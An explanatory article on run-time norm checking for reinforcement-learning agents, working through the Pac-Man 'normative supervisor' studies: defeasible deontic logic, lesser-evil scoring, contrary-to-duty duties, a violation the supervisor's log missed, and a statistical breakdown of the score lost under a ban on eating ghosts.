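# What an agent loses when its actions are checked against norms at run time

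## What does it mean to check an agent's actions against norms while it acts?

Run-time norm checking constrains an artificial agent, a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Before each choice, separate software compares the agent's available actions with a set of explicit norms, called the norm base, and removes any action that would break a norm. The agent then chooses from the remaining actions, called the compliant actions.

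The best-documented case is an agent that plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats its way through a maze while ghosts roam about. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) adds such a checker, called a normative supervisor, to an agent that had already learned to play the game. The supervisor's first version appeared in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021). The basic norm was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Understanding why the agent could lose anything by following such a small rule requires a little theory about how these agents learn and what a norm is.

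### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Week 1*, an introductory lesson from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), uses Pac-Man to explain the vocabulary. The state is what the player sees on the screen, the actions are the player's inputs, and the reward is the score from each step, which can be negative.

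The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much distant rewards count. The transition function gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards.

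Those probabilities make an environment stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a delivery drone moving on a grid in a southwest wind. If the drone steers north, it moves north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it northeast, which from some cells takes it into a building. In the Pac-Man test, the uncertainty comes from the ghosts, which move at random. A step towards a nearby ghost may or may not cause a collision, and the agent must choose its step before the ghost moves.

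A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The Pac-Man agent derives its policy from Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. A maze has far too many states for a table with one entry each, so the program estimates $Q$ as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food or whether a collision with a ghost is possible. After each step during training, it compares its old estimate with what the step revealed:

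$$\text{difference} = \left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The program then shifts each weight in proportion to this difference. After training, the policy is to take the available action with the highest Q-value in every state.

The term $\max_{a'}$ builds into every Q-value the assumption that the agent will be free to take the best-looking action in the next state and in each state after that. If someone later adds a filter that removes some of those actions, the Q-values still estimate returns for an agent without the filter.

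### What counts as a norm

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, separates regulative norms from constitutive ones. Regulative norms cover obligations (a driver must stop at a red light), prohibitions (Pac-Man must not eat ghosts) and permissions (an ambulance may pass the red light). One operator defines all three. If $O(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, then $p$ is forbidden when $O(\neg p)$ holds and permitted when it does not.

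That last kind of permission is weak, meaning only that there is no ban. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a ban that would otherwise apply. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues tried a strong permission that let Pac-Man freely eat more ghosts once it had broken the rule by eating one.

Constitutive norms are definitions of the form "in context $c$, $x$ counts as $y$". A standard example is that walking counts as moving. These definitions matter when a rule has to be enforced on a machine. The Pac-Man agent has five actions (North, South, East, West and Stop), and "eat a ghost" is not among them. A ban on eating ghosts therefore rules out none of these actions until a definition connects it to one of them, for instance that going north counts as eating a ghost when an edible ghost is within reach to the north.

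A more abstract norm needs a longer chain of definitions to connect it to specific actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a "benevolent" Pac-Man, whose single duty is to be benevolent at all times. Under one definition, eating a person counts as a failure of benevolence, and further definitions connect this to the game's ghosts and moves. Much of a norm base's content is in these definitions, and an error in them would lead a correctly working checker to enforce the wrong thing.

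Norms also have conditions and exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms in reinforcement learning, defines these so that they can be checked mechanically. A conditional norm becomes active when its condition follows from the knowledge base, the store of facts available to the reasoner. A prohibition of $p$ is violated when $p$ follows from that knowledge base. A permission not to do $p$ overrides an obligation to do $p$ when it applies as an exception. This reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) gives the textbook example, the rule that birds usually fly.

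Some norms apply only when another norm is violated. One version of the Pac-Man norm base adds that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it is awkward to express as points gained or lost.

### Three places to put a norm

The most direct way to make a learning agent respect a norm is to write the norm into the reward. To get examples of well-behaved play, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a policy on the ordinary game score with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. Nothing intervenes during play, so any compliance with the norm comes from the learned policy.

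An agent will still risk a penalty when the reward outweighs the expected loss, though. Eating a ghost normally earns 200 points, and the penalty turns that into a net loss of 800. A step that secures a 10-point pellet but carries a 1% chance of eating a ghost therefore has an expected value of 10 minus 8, or 2 points. An agent that maximises expected reward will take that step if no alternative has a higher expected value. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but not to zero. More generally, Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 article that penalising unsafe actions during learning does not guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one.

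A run-time filter leaves the reward and the policy alone and shrinks the menu. If $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$ and $C(s)$ the subset that passes the check, the agent's choice changes from

$$\arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a) \quad \text{to} \quad \arg\max_{a \in C(s)} Q(s,a).$$

The filter changes what the agent does only in states where the action with the highest Q-value would break a norm. If every available action breaks a norm, $C(s)$ is empty and the normative supervisor recommends a "lesser evil". Other filters let the agent choose first, then replace a noncompliant choice with a compliant one. These are easier to add to an existing system, but the filter, not the agent, selects the substitute.

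The best-known run-time filters are shields, which block actions classed as unsafe under a formal specification. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys them. Engineers typically compute a shield before the agent starts work, from the specification and a model of how the environment behaves. With that model, a shield can block an action that looks harmless but leads to a position from which the environment could force a violation later. The normative supervisor in the Pac-Man studies has no such model and checks one move at a time.

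The remaining place for a norm is in a planner, which works out a whole sequence of actions in advance and discards sequences that would break the norm. Earlier research on normative agents mostly took this approach, using programs built around explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A planner can avoid a trap several moves ahead, but it has to predict what each action leads to. The 2022 survey notes that learning a model and planning with it becomes impractical as the numbers of states and actions grow. The Pac-Man agent learned its Q-values by trial and error and has no model to plan with.

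### Why check at run time, and what it may cost

Neufeld and colleagues' first argument for checking at run time is that norms change. If norms are built into training, the policy has to be retrained from scratch after every amendment. Keeping them in a separate norm base makes it possible to edit the norms and continue using the same policy. Because the supervisor works out which actions comply afresh at every step, an amendment can even take effect while the agent is operating. A shield computed in advance doesn't allow this, since it has to be recomputed for each new specification.

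Their other main argument is that decisions can be explained. A learned policy is a set of weights, and nobody can tell from them why a given action does or does not comply. The supervisor works out whether an action complies by explicit logical steps from listed norms. Whenever the agent has no compliant action, the supervisor writes a report giving the positions of everyone in the maze and the available actions. The researchers used these reports to find weak spots in their norm base and to write more rules.

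This second benefit depends on how the filter is built, since a filter can check actions at run time and still explain very little. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields, which rigorous formal methods generate automatically, are often about as hard for people to interpret as the learned systems they guard. The Pac-Man supervisor is readable because people wrote its norms as short rules and its logic records its steps.

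The disadvantage is the compliance cost, which is the fall in win rate or average score when the same agent plays under the check. It can arise because a norm forbids something that earns reward, so any agent that obeys will earn less, however well it plays. The filter may also push the agent from its best action to its second best, which the agent itself estimates to be worth less.

The agent learned its Q-values without the filter, so its policy can keep steering towards actions the filter will refuse. Keeping the norms separate lets people change them without retraining, but it also means the policy doesn't take them into account, which is probably a disadvantage at least some of the time. Neufeld and colleagues name the inability to plan and the complete decoupling of policy and norms as shortcomings, because the agent takes no steps to avoid a situation in which every move is a violation.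 Each check also takes computing time, which matters more for a vehicle than for a game.

The loss also depends on how much risk the filter allows. In a simulation that Könighofer and colleagues ran for their 2025 article, a shield that allowed no risk of collision sent a delivery drone the long way round a building, and the final reward was lower than with shields that allowed a little risk. But the 2022 survey reports several papers in which enforcing safety during learning improved the agent's performance, in cases where the safe actions also earned high reward.

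### The Pac-Man test

A good test of what an agent loses by complying therefore needs a norm that conflicts with the reward. The test used in 2021 and 2022 runs on a version of Pac-Man that DeNero and Klein, in *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*, describe as material for an introductory course at Berkeley. Neufeld and colleagues took the maze and the central norm from Noothigattu and colleagues, who had wanted an agent to learn the norm from examples of play.

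The maze is a grid of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. The scoring is as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −1 |
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Winning, by eating all the food pellets | +500 |
| Losing, by colliding with a ghost that is not scared | −500 |

The maze also has two power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and is dangerous again.

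Noothigattu and colleagues used these rules to calculate an upper bound on the score. The food is worth 970 points and the win 500. With two power pellets, Pac-Man can eat each of the two ghosts at most twice, which adds 800. Clearing the maze takes more than 100 steps, so the player loses at least 100 points for time. The upper bound is therefore 2,170 points, or 1,370 for a player who may not eat ghosts.

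The ban on eating ghosts, which the researchers call "vegan" Pac-Man, is useful because it forbids something the agent is highly rewarded for. A ban on something the agent never does would not lower its score, so we would learn nothing from it. Eating ghosts accounts for 800 of 2,170 possible points, more than a third, so an agent trained only on the score has a strong incentive to learn it. Violations are also easy to count, since each ghost eaten is one violation. Because the ghosts move at random, the agent cannot always tell whether a step will break the rule, so whoever builds the checker must decide how much risk to allow. The check used in the studies is cautious and forbids any action that could lead to eating a ghost.

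The game is a limited test of ethics. Neufeld and colleagues said in 2021 that it offers few chances to work with meaningful norms, and a single prohibition with no competing duty is about the easiest case for a norm base to handle. The game has still become something of a common benchmark. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* used a different rule language on the same game and compared its results with the supervisor's.

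The game also makes it easier to measure what the agent loses. An agent can win by eating only the food pellets, never a ghost, so it can lose points without losing games. Up to 800 points of any drop in score may come from the norm itself, since even a flawless player would lose them by obeying it. The norm doesn't prevent winning, so a drop in the share of games won suggests that something in the check, or in how the policy copes with it, is hindering the agent.

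## How does the supervisor decide which actions to forbid?

At every step, the Pac-Man agent's localisation module finds each character's position and the moves the walls allow. The normative supervisor then filters those moves, and the policy chooses from those that remain.

In their 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues list the supervisor's only inputs as Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available actions. The supervisor does not receive the Q-values. It also receives no information about the food pellets, because no norm refers to them. Anything else the check needs, such as the fact that Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts, has to come from the norm base.

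One translator turns the game state into facts, and another turns the norm base into rules. SPINdle, a theorem prover, then uses these facts and rules to derive which actions the norms forbid.

### Rules that can be overridden

SPINdle works in defeasible deontic logic. Traffic rules illustrate its main elements:

| Element | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | $a \to b$ | If $a$, then $b$, without exception | An ambulance is a vehicle |
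| Defeasible rule | $a \Rightarrow b$ | If $a$, then $b$, unless there is evidence to the contrary | At a red light, a driver must stop |
| Defeater | $a \rightsquigarrow b$ | If $a$, nobody can use a defeasible rule to conclude "not $b$" | An ambulance on call may drive on |
| Priority relation | $r_2 > r_1$ | Rule $r_2$ wins if the two conflict | A police officer's order to drive on outranks the light |

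A defeater blocks a conclusion without establishing its opposite. It permits the ambulance driver to drive on but doesn't require it, whereas the driver whom the officer waves through must go. When the researchers let Pac-Man eat more ghosts after a first violation, they wrote that permission as a defeater of the original ban.

The subscript on a rule's arrow shows what kind of norm the rule expresses. A rule with $\Rightarrow_O$ imposes a duty, so $\Rightarrow_O \neg p$ bans $p$. A rule with $\to_C$ establishes a fact that holds by definition.

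To prove a duty, SPINdle needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite. Each of those must either fail to apply or be overridden by a stronger rule. In the basic Pac-Man norm base, no rule opposes the ban on eating ghosts, so the proof is short. Neufeld and colleagues still made the ban defeasible so that they could add exceptions later without rewriting it.

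### One move, worked through

Suppose Pac-Man is in a north-south corridor at (2,3), which is column 2, row 3, with rows numbered from the bottom. A scared ghost is two cells north, at (2,5), and the other ghost is far away. The walls limit Pac-Man to three actions: North, South and Stop.

The first translator writes down the facts: $pacman_{2,3}$, $ghost_{2,5}$ and $scared_{ghost}$. The norm itself is a rule with nothing in front of the arrow, which means that it always applies:

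$$\Rightarrow_O \neg eat_{pacman,ghost}$$

The prover cannot yet connect this ban to any of the three actions. Two definitions close the gap, and the first says when a ghost is "in range" of a move. Going north would take Pac-Man to (2,4). The distance from there to the ghost, counted in columns plus rows, is $|2-2| + |5-4| = 1$. A ghost one cell from the target cell could enter it on its next move, so the second translator adds

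$$pacman_{2,3},\; ghost_{2,5} \to_C inNorthRange_{pacman,ghost}.$$

The other definition says that going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and in range. The prover has to get from a ban on eating to a ban on moving, so the translator writes the definition in that direction:

$$scared_{ghost},\; inNorthRange_{pacman,ghost},\; O(\neg eat_{pacman,ghost}) \Rightarrow_O \neg North$$

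SPINdle can now derive the ban on North. The positions put the ghost in range, the norm forbids eating it, and the last rule turns that into a ban on North. The other two actions are allowed because the ghost would be out of range, three cells from Pac-Man if he goes south and two if he stands still.

The supervisor starts with the full list of available actions and deletes each one that SPINdle has proved forbidden, which leaves only South and Stop. If the Q-values were, say, 310 for North, 120 for South and 115 for Stop, the agent would go south instead of north, which it would have chosen without the supervisor.

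The two published versions define range slightly differently. The 2022 article sets the distance from the target cell at exactly one, which, taken literally, would let Pac-Man step onto a scared ghost already in that cell. Neufeld and colleagues wrote "one or fewer" in 2021 and used a ghost in the target cell as their example. Only the wider definition makes sense of the norm.

At every step, the translator writes new range definitions for only the current positions. A complete set would need a rule for every pair of nearby cells in the maze, and the researchers found it faster to keep the list short. The whole theory for one step rarely had more than 50 rules.

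This procedure handles bans better than positive duties. Suppose a norm requires Pac-Man to retreat, and going south and going west both count as retreating. Either action should satisfy the norm, but if the rules simply apply the duty to each action, SPINdle derives that South and West are both obligatory. The supervisor also uses what *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* calls non-concurrence constraints, which allow the agent only one action at a time. A duty to go south therefore forbids going west, and vice versa, so the theory becomes contradictory.

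Neufeld (2023) works through an abstract version of this problem in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and offers another procedure. It tests each available action by running the prover on the assumption that the agent takes that action, and rejects the action if something obligatory then fails to happen. South and West would both pass. This requires one run of the prover per action, whereas the original procedure finds the compliant actions in a single run. The Pac-Man experiments use the original procedure, which is adequate because nearly all of their norms are bans.

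### A check that assumes the worst

In the worked example, going north might have been harmless, because Pac-Man eats the ghost only if it comes south. Scared ghosts move at only half speed, but half a cell is enough. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Pac-Man eats a scared ghost as soon as they are less than one cell apart on both axes.

Suppose the ghost is at a crossing and equally likely to take each of four exits. North then has a one in four chance of leading to a violation, but the check forbids it as if the violation were certain, because the rules contain no probabilities. Neufeld and colleagues call this a "cautious" model of action and treat any action that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation. The caution comes from the definition of range, so making the agent bolder would require changing that definition or adding a probability threshold,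 but not changing the ban on eating ghosts.

Since Pac-Man and a ghost can each move at most one cell per step, only scared ghosts within two cells matter. That leaves three relative positions. Applying the range definition to each of them, for a ghost somewhere to the north, gives the following:

| Position of the scared ghost | Actions the check removes |
|---|---|
| Two cells north | North |
| One cell north and one cell east | North and East, where the walls allow them |
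| One cell north | North and Stop |

Like the other actions, Stop has its own definition of range, given in the last row, because Pac-Man can do something wrong even by standing still. A scared ghost can wander into a stationary Pac-Man, which then eats it.

The check forbids nothing when the ghosts are more than two cells away. Pac-Man can therefore enter a corridor with a scared ghost at each end, because neither ghost is in range yet, and have nowhere to go two moves later.

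### When no action complies

Neufeld and colleagues prove that under the ban on eating ghosts, the check can remove every action in only two kinds of position. In the first, Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with two exits and a scared ghost within reach of each. In the second, it is in a dead end, with a scared ghost in the neighbouring cell that is its only way out.

Their proof takes cases by the number of exits Pac-Man has. With one exit, a ghost right next to Pac-Man rules out both moving and standing still. With two exits, both ghosts are needed to rule out every action, and at least one of them must be right next to Pac-Man, or Pac-Man could wait. With three or four exits, two ghosts can't block them all. This last case depends on the corridors being one cell wide, so a ghost covers only one exit at a time. In an open area, as the table above shows, a ghost on the diagonal covers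 two.

Almost all the forced violations in the researchers' logs happened when the agent was trapped between two ghosts. The dead end came up once in two thousand games.

In one of the logged traps, Pac-Man has a scared ghost directly to its east and another just around the corner to the northwest. Going east would take it into the first ghost's cell. If it stands still, that ghost may come to it. Going west would take it next to the second ghost. The check removes all three actions, so the supervisor has to choose a lesser evil.

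It does this by scoring each available action. The supervisor temporarily adds to the theory the fact that the action is obligatory, and runs SPINdle again. Facts override defeasible rules, so supposing that East is obligatory defeats every rule that forbids East. SPINdle keeps a log of which rules took effect and which lost to something stronger, and the score is the difference:

$$\text{score} = \text{norms applied} - \text{norms defeated}$$

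Rules whose conditions don't hold in the current state don't affect an action's score. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring action to the policy, or all of the highest-scoring actions if several tie. The researchers took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century philosopher of the Indian Mīmāṃsā school. To settle conflicts among the commands of the Vedas, he preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

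In the logged trap, East, West and Stop all get the same score, so the supervisor returns all three and the policy chooses among them. This is a problem if the policy has learned to hunt scared ghosts. Going east makes eating a ghost certain, while the other two actions only risk it. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the cautious definitions assume the worst about every action and so class all three as violations.

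The score also depends on how the norms are written. Each rule counts once, however serious it is, and a duplicated rule counts twice. Neufeld used this in a variant where Pac-Man should spare the blue ghost if it has to eat one of the two. Adding a second ban on eating the blue ghost meant that eating it broke one more rule. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange without the second ban. It ate both blue ghosts in dead ends, where it could not eat the orange one instead.

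This works for two ghosts but would work poorly for a large norm base, since whoever adds a rule would have to check how it shifts every existing balance. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* gives norms explicit levels instead. Its solver minimises violations at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties, so no number of lower-level norms can outweigh a higher-level one. It also allows weights within a level, for cases where several lesser duties together should match a greater one.

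A more basic weakness, which Neufeld acknowledges, is that he couldn't prove in general that the action with the best score breaks the fewest norms, because the result depends on how the definitions are written. His alternative procedure supposes each action in turn, counts the duties it would leave unfulfilled, and picks the action with the lowest count. There is a proof that this action breaks the fewest norms, but it doesn't take into account how much each violation matters.

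### Duties that begin with a violation

The three-way tie disappears if a norm covers what Pac-Man should do once it can't avoid a violation. The contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still while eating a ghost does this:

$$eat_{pacman,ghost} \Rightarrow_O Stop$$

They modelled it on a puzzle by the philosopher James Forrester, in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. If Smith does murder Jones, we want to conclude that he should do it gently, without concluding that the murder was acceptable.

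Adding the rule isn't enough, because the new duty needs a link from a move to the eating it involves, and the existing definitions only lead from a ban on eating to a ban on moving. The researchers therefore added rules for each action. For instance, if North is obligatory and a scared ghost is in range to the north, then eating the ghost is obligatory too. These rules take priority over the ban, so supposing that North is obligatory defeats it. Neufeld's dissertation adds a further rule for inferring that the eating actually takes place. The new duty needs this rule because it applies when Pac-Man eats a ghost, not when Pac-Man ought to eat one.

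The supervisor can now score the logged trap again. If East is obligatory, Pac-Man eats a ghost, and the new rule requires Stop. Pac-Man can't both go East and stop, so that assumption defeats both the new rule and the ban on eating ghosts. The same is true of West. If Stop is obligatory, Pac-Man still counts as eating a ghost but obeys the new rule. Stop breaks one norm, while East and West each break two, so the supervisor recommends only Stop.

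The supervisor still files a violation report, because the ban on eating ghosts remains in force and Pac-Man has broken it. In this position, the extra duty also happens to lower the actual risk of eating one, because when Pac-Man stands still, it eats a ghost only if the ghost beside it moves toward it.

Duties of this kind are the main reason for using such an elaborate logic. Many shields use linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or eventually be true, and Neufeld tested how well it handles such duties. The test used a simple computer game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate with its attackers by giving up its goods.

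When Neufeld translated both norms into temporal logic, they amounted to a ban on ever being in danger. The only way out of the merchant's home area was dangerous, so the merchant could never leave. When Neufeld dropped the ban and kept the duty to negotiate, the best route ran through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them. When the supervisor used the alternative procedure, the merchant crossed the area it couldn't avoid, gave up its goods when attacked, and then took the safe route around the other.

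This is good evidence that the logic can express something that Neufeld's translation into temporal logic could not. But it is only one example, in a small world where every action has a predictable result, and he leaves open the possibility that a more elaborate set of temporal specifications might handle such cases.

### A violation that left no report

The supervisor detects and records forced violations, but Neufeld and colleagues also found a violation that it missed. In a trial of 100 games with a more lenient norm base, which protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost and the supervisor did not report a violation.

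Pac-Man and the blue ghost were both about to enter a power pellet's cell, and the ghost was not yet scared. The definition that connects moving with eating applies only to scared ghosts, so the move passed the check. Pac-Man moved and ate the pellet. The game immediately made the ghost scared, before determining which had eaten the other, so Pac-Man ate the ghost.

The theorem prover correctly found the move compliant under the facts and rules it had. The fault was in a definition, which said that only a ghost that is scared now can be eaten on the next step. That is nearly always true, and the exception is easy to overlook when writing the definition. In 2021 the researchers compared the case to an agent that acts unethically because it can't recognise the act as unethical. In 2022 they compared it to an agent whose circumstances change after it has committed itself. The earlier comparison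 seems closer, since the supervisor already had the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost. If the norm base had also included the pellet's location, the supervisor could have used a rule to predict the danger.

The researchers wrote such a rule by marking the hazardous places in the maze as "danger" and forbidding Pac-Man to enter them while a ghost was near. In another 100 games with the new rule, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, since Pac-Man had eaten only one before the rule was added. In later runs of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the rule.

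The missing report is a more serious problem than the missing rule, because the supervisor reports only positions with no compliant action. Its log can therefore show where the norms are impossible to obey, but not where the definitions are wrong. The researchers noticed this case because the game separately counts the ghosts that Pac-Man eats. Without an independent count, an agent could keep breaking a norm while the log showed perfect compliance.

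## How much does a single prohibition cost?

The game's own count of eaten ghosts, which exposed the violation missing from the log, also helps to show what the agent gives up by obeying. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$, meaning its average over a very large number of games. If $\pi$ is the policy the agent learned, and $\pi_C$ is the same policy choosing only among actions that pass the check, the compliance cost in points is

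$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_C).$$

This difference combines the points that the norm puts out of reach of any obedient agent with the points lost because the policy learned without the filter. To separate the two, imagine another policy, $\pi^*$, which has the highest expected score of all policies that obey the norm. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_C) = \underbrace{J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)}_{\text{loss from the norm}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_C)}_{\text{loss from filtering}}.$$

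If the unchecked agent averaged 1,600 points, the best player that obeyed the norm 1,300, and the checked agent 1,200, the checked agent would lose 400 points, 300 from the norm and 100 from filtering. Better engineering could recover some of the 100, but the 300 could be recovered only by changing the norm.

Nobody has measured $J(\pi^*)$ for Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues say only that a better compliant policy might emerge if the norms were part of training. The experiments therefore show directly how much the agent loses in total, but we can only put rough limits on the two parts of that loss.

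### A thousand games with and without the ban

For the 2022 article, the researchers trained each agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. They used two learned policies. The "hungry" policy came from a learning program that distinguishes scared ghosts from dangerous ones, and the agent learned to hunt the scared ones for points. The "safe" policy came from a program that doesn't make this distinction, so the agent learned to avoid all ghosts. An agent that moved at random was a further baseline.

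| Policy | Check | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Hunting | Ghost ban | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.043 |
| Avoiding | None | 90.5% | 1,208.11 | 0.067 |
| Avoiding | Ghost ban | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.020 |
| Random | None | 0% | −445.44 | 0.014 |
| Random | Ghost ban | 0% | −449.13 | 0.003 |

Under the ban, the hunting policy lost 398 points, a quarter of its score, but won almost exactly as many games as before. The avoiding policy lost nothing because it had never earned much from ghosts. How much an agent loses under the same norm and filter can therefore depend on what it has learned to do.

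With the check in place, the hunter scored about as well as an unchecked agent that had never learned to hunt (1,210 points against 1,208). It still ate more than twice as many ghosts as the avoiding policy under the same check (43 against 20 in 1,000 games), probably because the supervisor checks one move at a time and can't stop the hunter from staying close to scared ghosts until it has no compliant move left.

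The unchecked random agent ate only 14 ghosts in 1,000 games, fewer than the checked hunter did. It never won a game and probably seldom survived long enough to eat a power pellet and then catch a ghost. A low number of violations is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour unless the agent can also do its task.

### How much of this is luck?

The ghosts move at random, so the same agent would win a slightly different number of games if the researchers repeated the test. For an agent whose true chance of winning is $p$, the typical size of this sampling error over $n$ games is

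$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 games and about 1 point for 1,000. For the difference between two runs, it rises to about 4 points and 1.3 points, because both runs vary by chance. Chance alone could easily produce differences of up to twice that size.

By this standard, neither change in win rate in the 2022 results is evidence of a real effect. The hunting policy's win rate fell by 0.2 points and the avoiding policy's rose by 0.9. Luck alone would often produce an increase as large as the second, which Neufeld and colleagues remark on as nearly a whole percentage point. The ban could also have lowered the hunting policy's true win rate by 2 or 3 points, and this test would probably have missed it.

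The smaller tests of 2021 are much harder to read. Neufeld and colleagues gave their agents 100 test games each in that year, and these were the results:

| Policy | Check | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | None | 87% | 1,503.5 |
| Hunting | Ghost ban | 92% | 1,211.67 |
| Avoiding | None | 88% | 1,189.4 |
| Avoiding | Ghost ban | 89% | 1,193.39 |

The hunter won five more games in every hundred with the ban than without it. That difference is barely larger than the typical error for such a comparison, and it disappeared in the longer test.

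The checked hunter also ate no ghosts in 2021, which the researchers reported as full compliance. However, 100 games without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 100, and in 2022 the rate was a little over 4 per 100. The agents also differed, because the earlier ones had trained on only 100 games.

The "danger" rule, which kept Pac-Man away from hazardous places when a ghost was near, is the clearest example of why a loss measured in a small test may not recur in a larger one. Over 1,000 games with better-trained agents, wins went from 89.3% without the rule to 90.1% with it, and the average score went from 1,343.8 to 1,361.06. Over 100 games in which the norms protected only the blue ghost, adding the rule had seemed to cut wins from 94% to 87% and the average score from 1,413.8 to 1,336.2.

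Scores have sampling error too. The researchers published no standard deviations, but we can estimate them roughly from the rules of the game. A win is worth about 1,000 points more than a loss, and the agents win nine games in ten, so the standard deviation of a single game's score must be at least about 300 points. The typical error is then about 10 points for an average over 1,000 games, and about 13 for the difference between two such averages. The avoiding policy's gain of 9 points could easily be luck, but the hunter's loss of 398 is too large to explain that way.

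These estimates account only for luck in the test games. Two agents that each train for 250 games will also end up with somewhat different weights. Neufeld and colleagues give one result for each combination of policy and norms, so their results don't show how much the loss in performance varies from one trained agent to another.

### Where the 398 points went

Most of the hunter's loss came from eating fewer ghosts. It ate 1.697 fewer per game, which at 200 points each comes to 339 points. Its win rate also fell by 0.2 percentage points, which accounts for another 2 points. Under the scoring rules, the remaining 56 or so points can only have come from uneaten food or extra time.

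The filter probably isn't the cause of those 56 points, even though an agent that has to go around ghosts needs more steps, because a similar gap appears without it. When the avoiding policy plays with no filter, it averages 399 points less than the unchecked hunter. Ghosts account for 335 of those points and wins for 4, which leaves about 60.

The published figures for the unchecked hunter are a little odd. Once its ghost points and the points for wins and losses are subtracted, it appears to have lost only 119 points per game to time and uneaten food combined. Its average game would therefore have lasted at most 119 steps, and that long only if it left no food even in the games it lost. An agent's average game is unlikely to be that short, since the checked hunter's best game in 2021 scored 1,350 without any ghost points, which corresponds to a win in 120 steps.

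A simpler explanation is that the published average of 1.74 ghosts is too low. An average of about 2 would make the figures add up, and *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* gives around 2 ghosts per game for the agents of Noothigattu and colleagues when they largely ignored the norm. The 2021 results have no such gap. The hunter lost 340 points for ghosts and gained about 50 from its extra wins, which explains all but about 2 points of the 292-point fall in its score. Ghosts therefore account for at least 85% of the loss in 2022, and perhaps for nearly all of it.

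This shows which points disappeared, but not exactly how much of the loss comes from the norm and how much from filtering, because the best obedient player might make up for some of the missing ghosts by winning more often. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 points, so $J(\pi^*)$ can't exceed that. The norm must therefore account for at least 238 of the 398 points lost, and filtering for at most 160.

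The loss from filtering is probably well below 160 points, because an agent could average 1,370 only by winning every game in 100 steps against ghosts that move unpredictably. A more realistic comparison is the policy that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to avoid eating ghosts, which averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. If a good player that obeys the norm can score roughly that much, the hunter lost about 59 points to filtering and about 339 to the norm itself.

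That estimate is uncertain because it rests on 100 games, so luck alone could shift it by 30 points or more. Noothigattu and colleagues also seem to have started with a stronger agent, since their policy trained on score alone averaged 1,675.86. Their ghost-avoiding policy, which used no run-time filter, scored 407 points lower than that, a slightly larger drop than the 398 points the hunter lost under the supervisor.

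The definition of "loss from filtering" is also too broad, because it counts the whole gap between a player and the best obedient one, and the filter causes only part of that gap. An agent trained on 250 games with a few simple features is a mediocre player that loses about one game in ten even when nothing restricts it. The results do support the claim that the supervisor brought the hunter down to the level of an ordinary agent that leaves ghosts alone, but no lower.

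### Did performance suffer?

Neufeld and colleagues write that the agent's performance "did not suffer" under the supervisor, both when reporting their results and in their conclusion. They make an exception for the hunter's score, which they say necessarily fell because of the restrictions.

For games won, the claim holds to within about 3 percentage points. The exception for points is large, because the agent learned to maximise its score and lost a quarter of it. Losing the ghost points was necessary, since no obedient agent could have earned them. We would have to measure $J(\pi^*)$ to know whether the rest of the loss was necessary.

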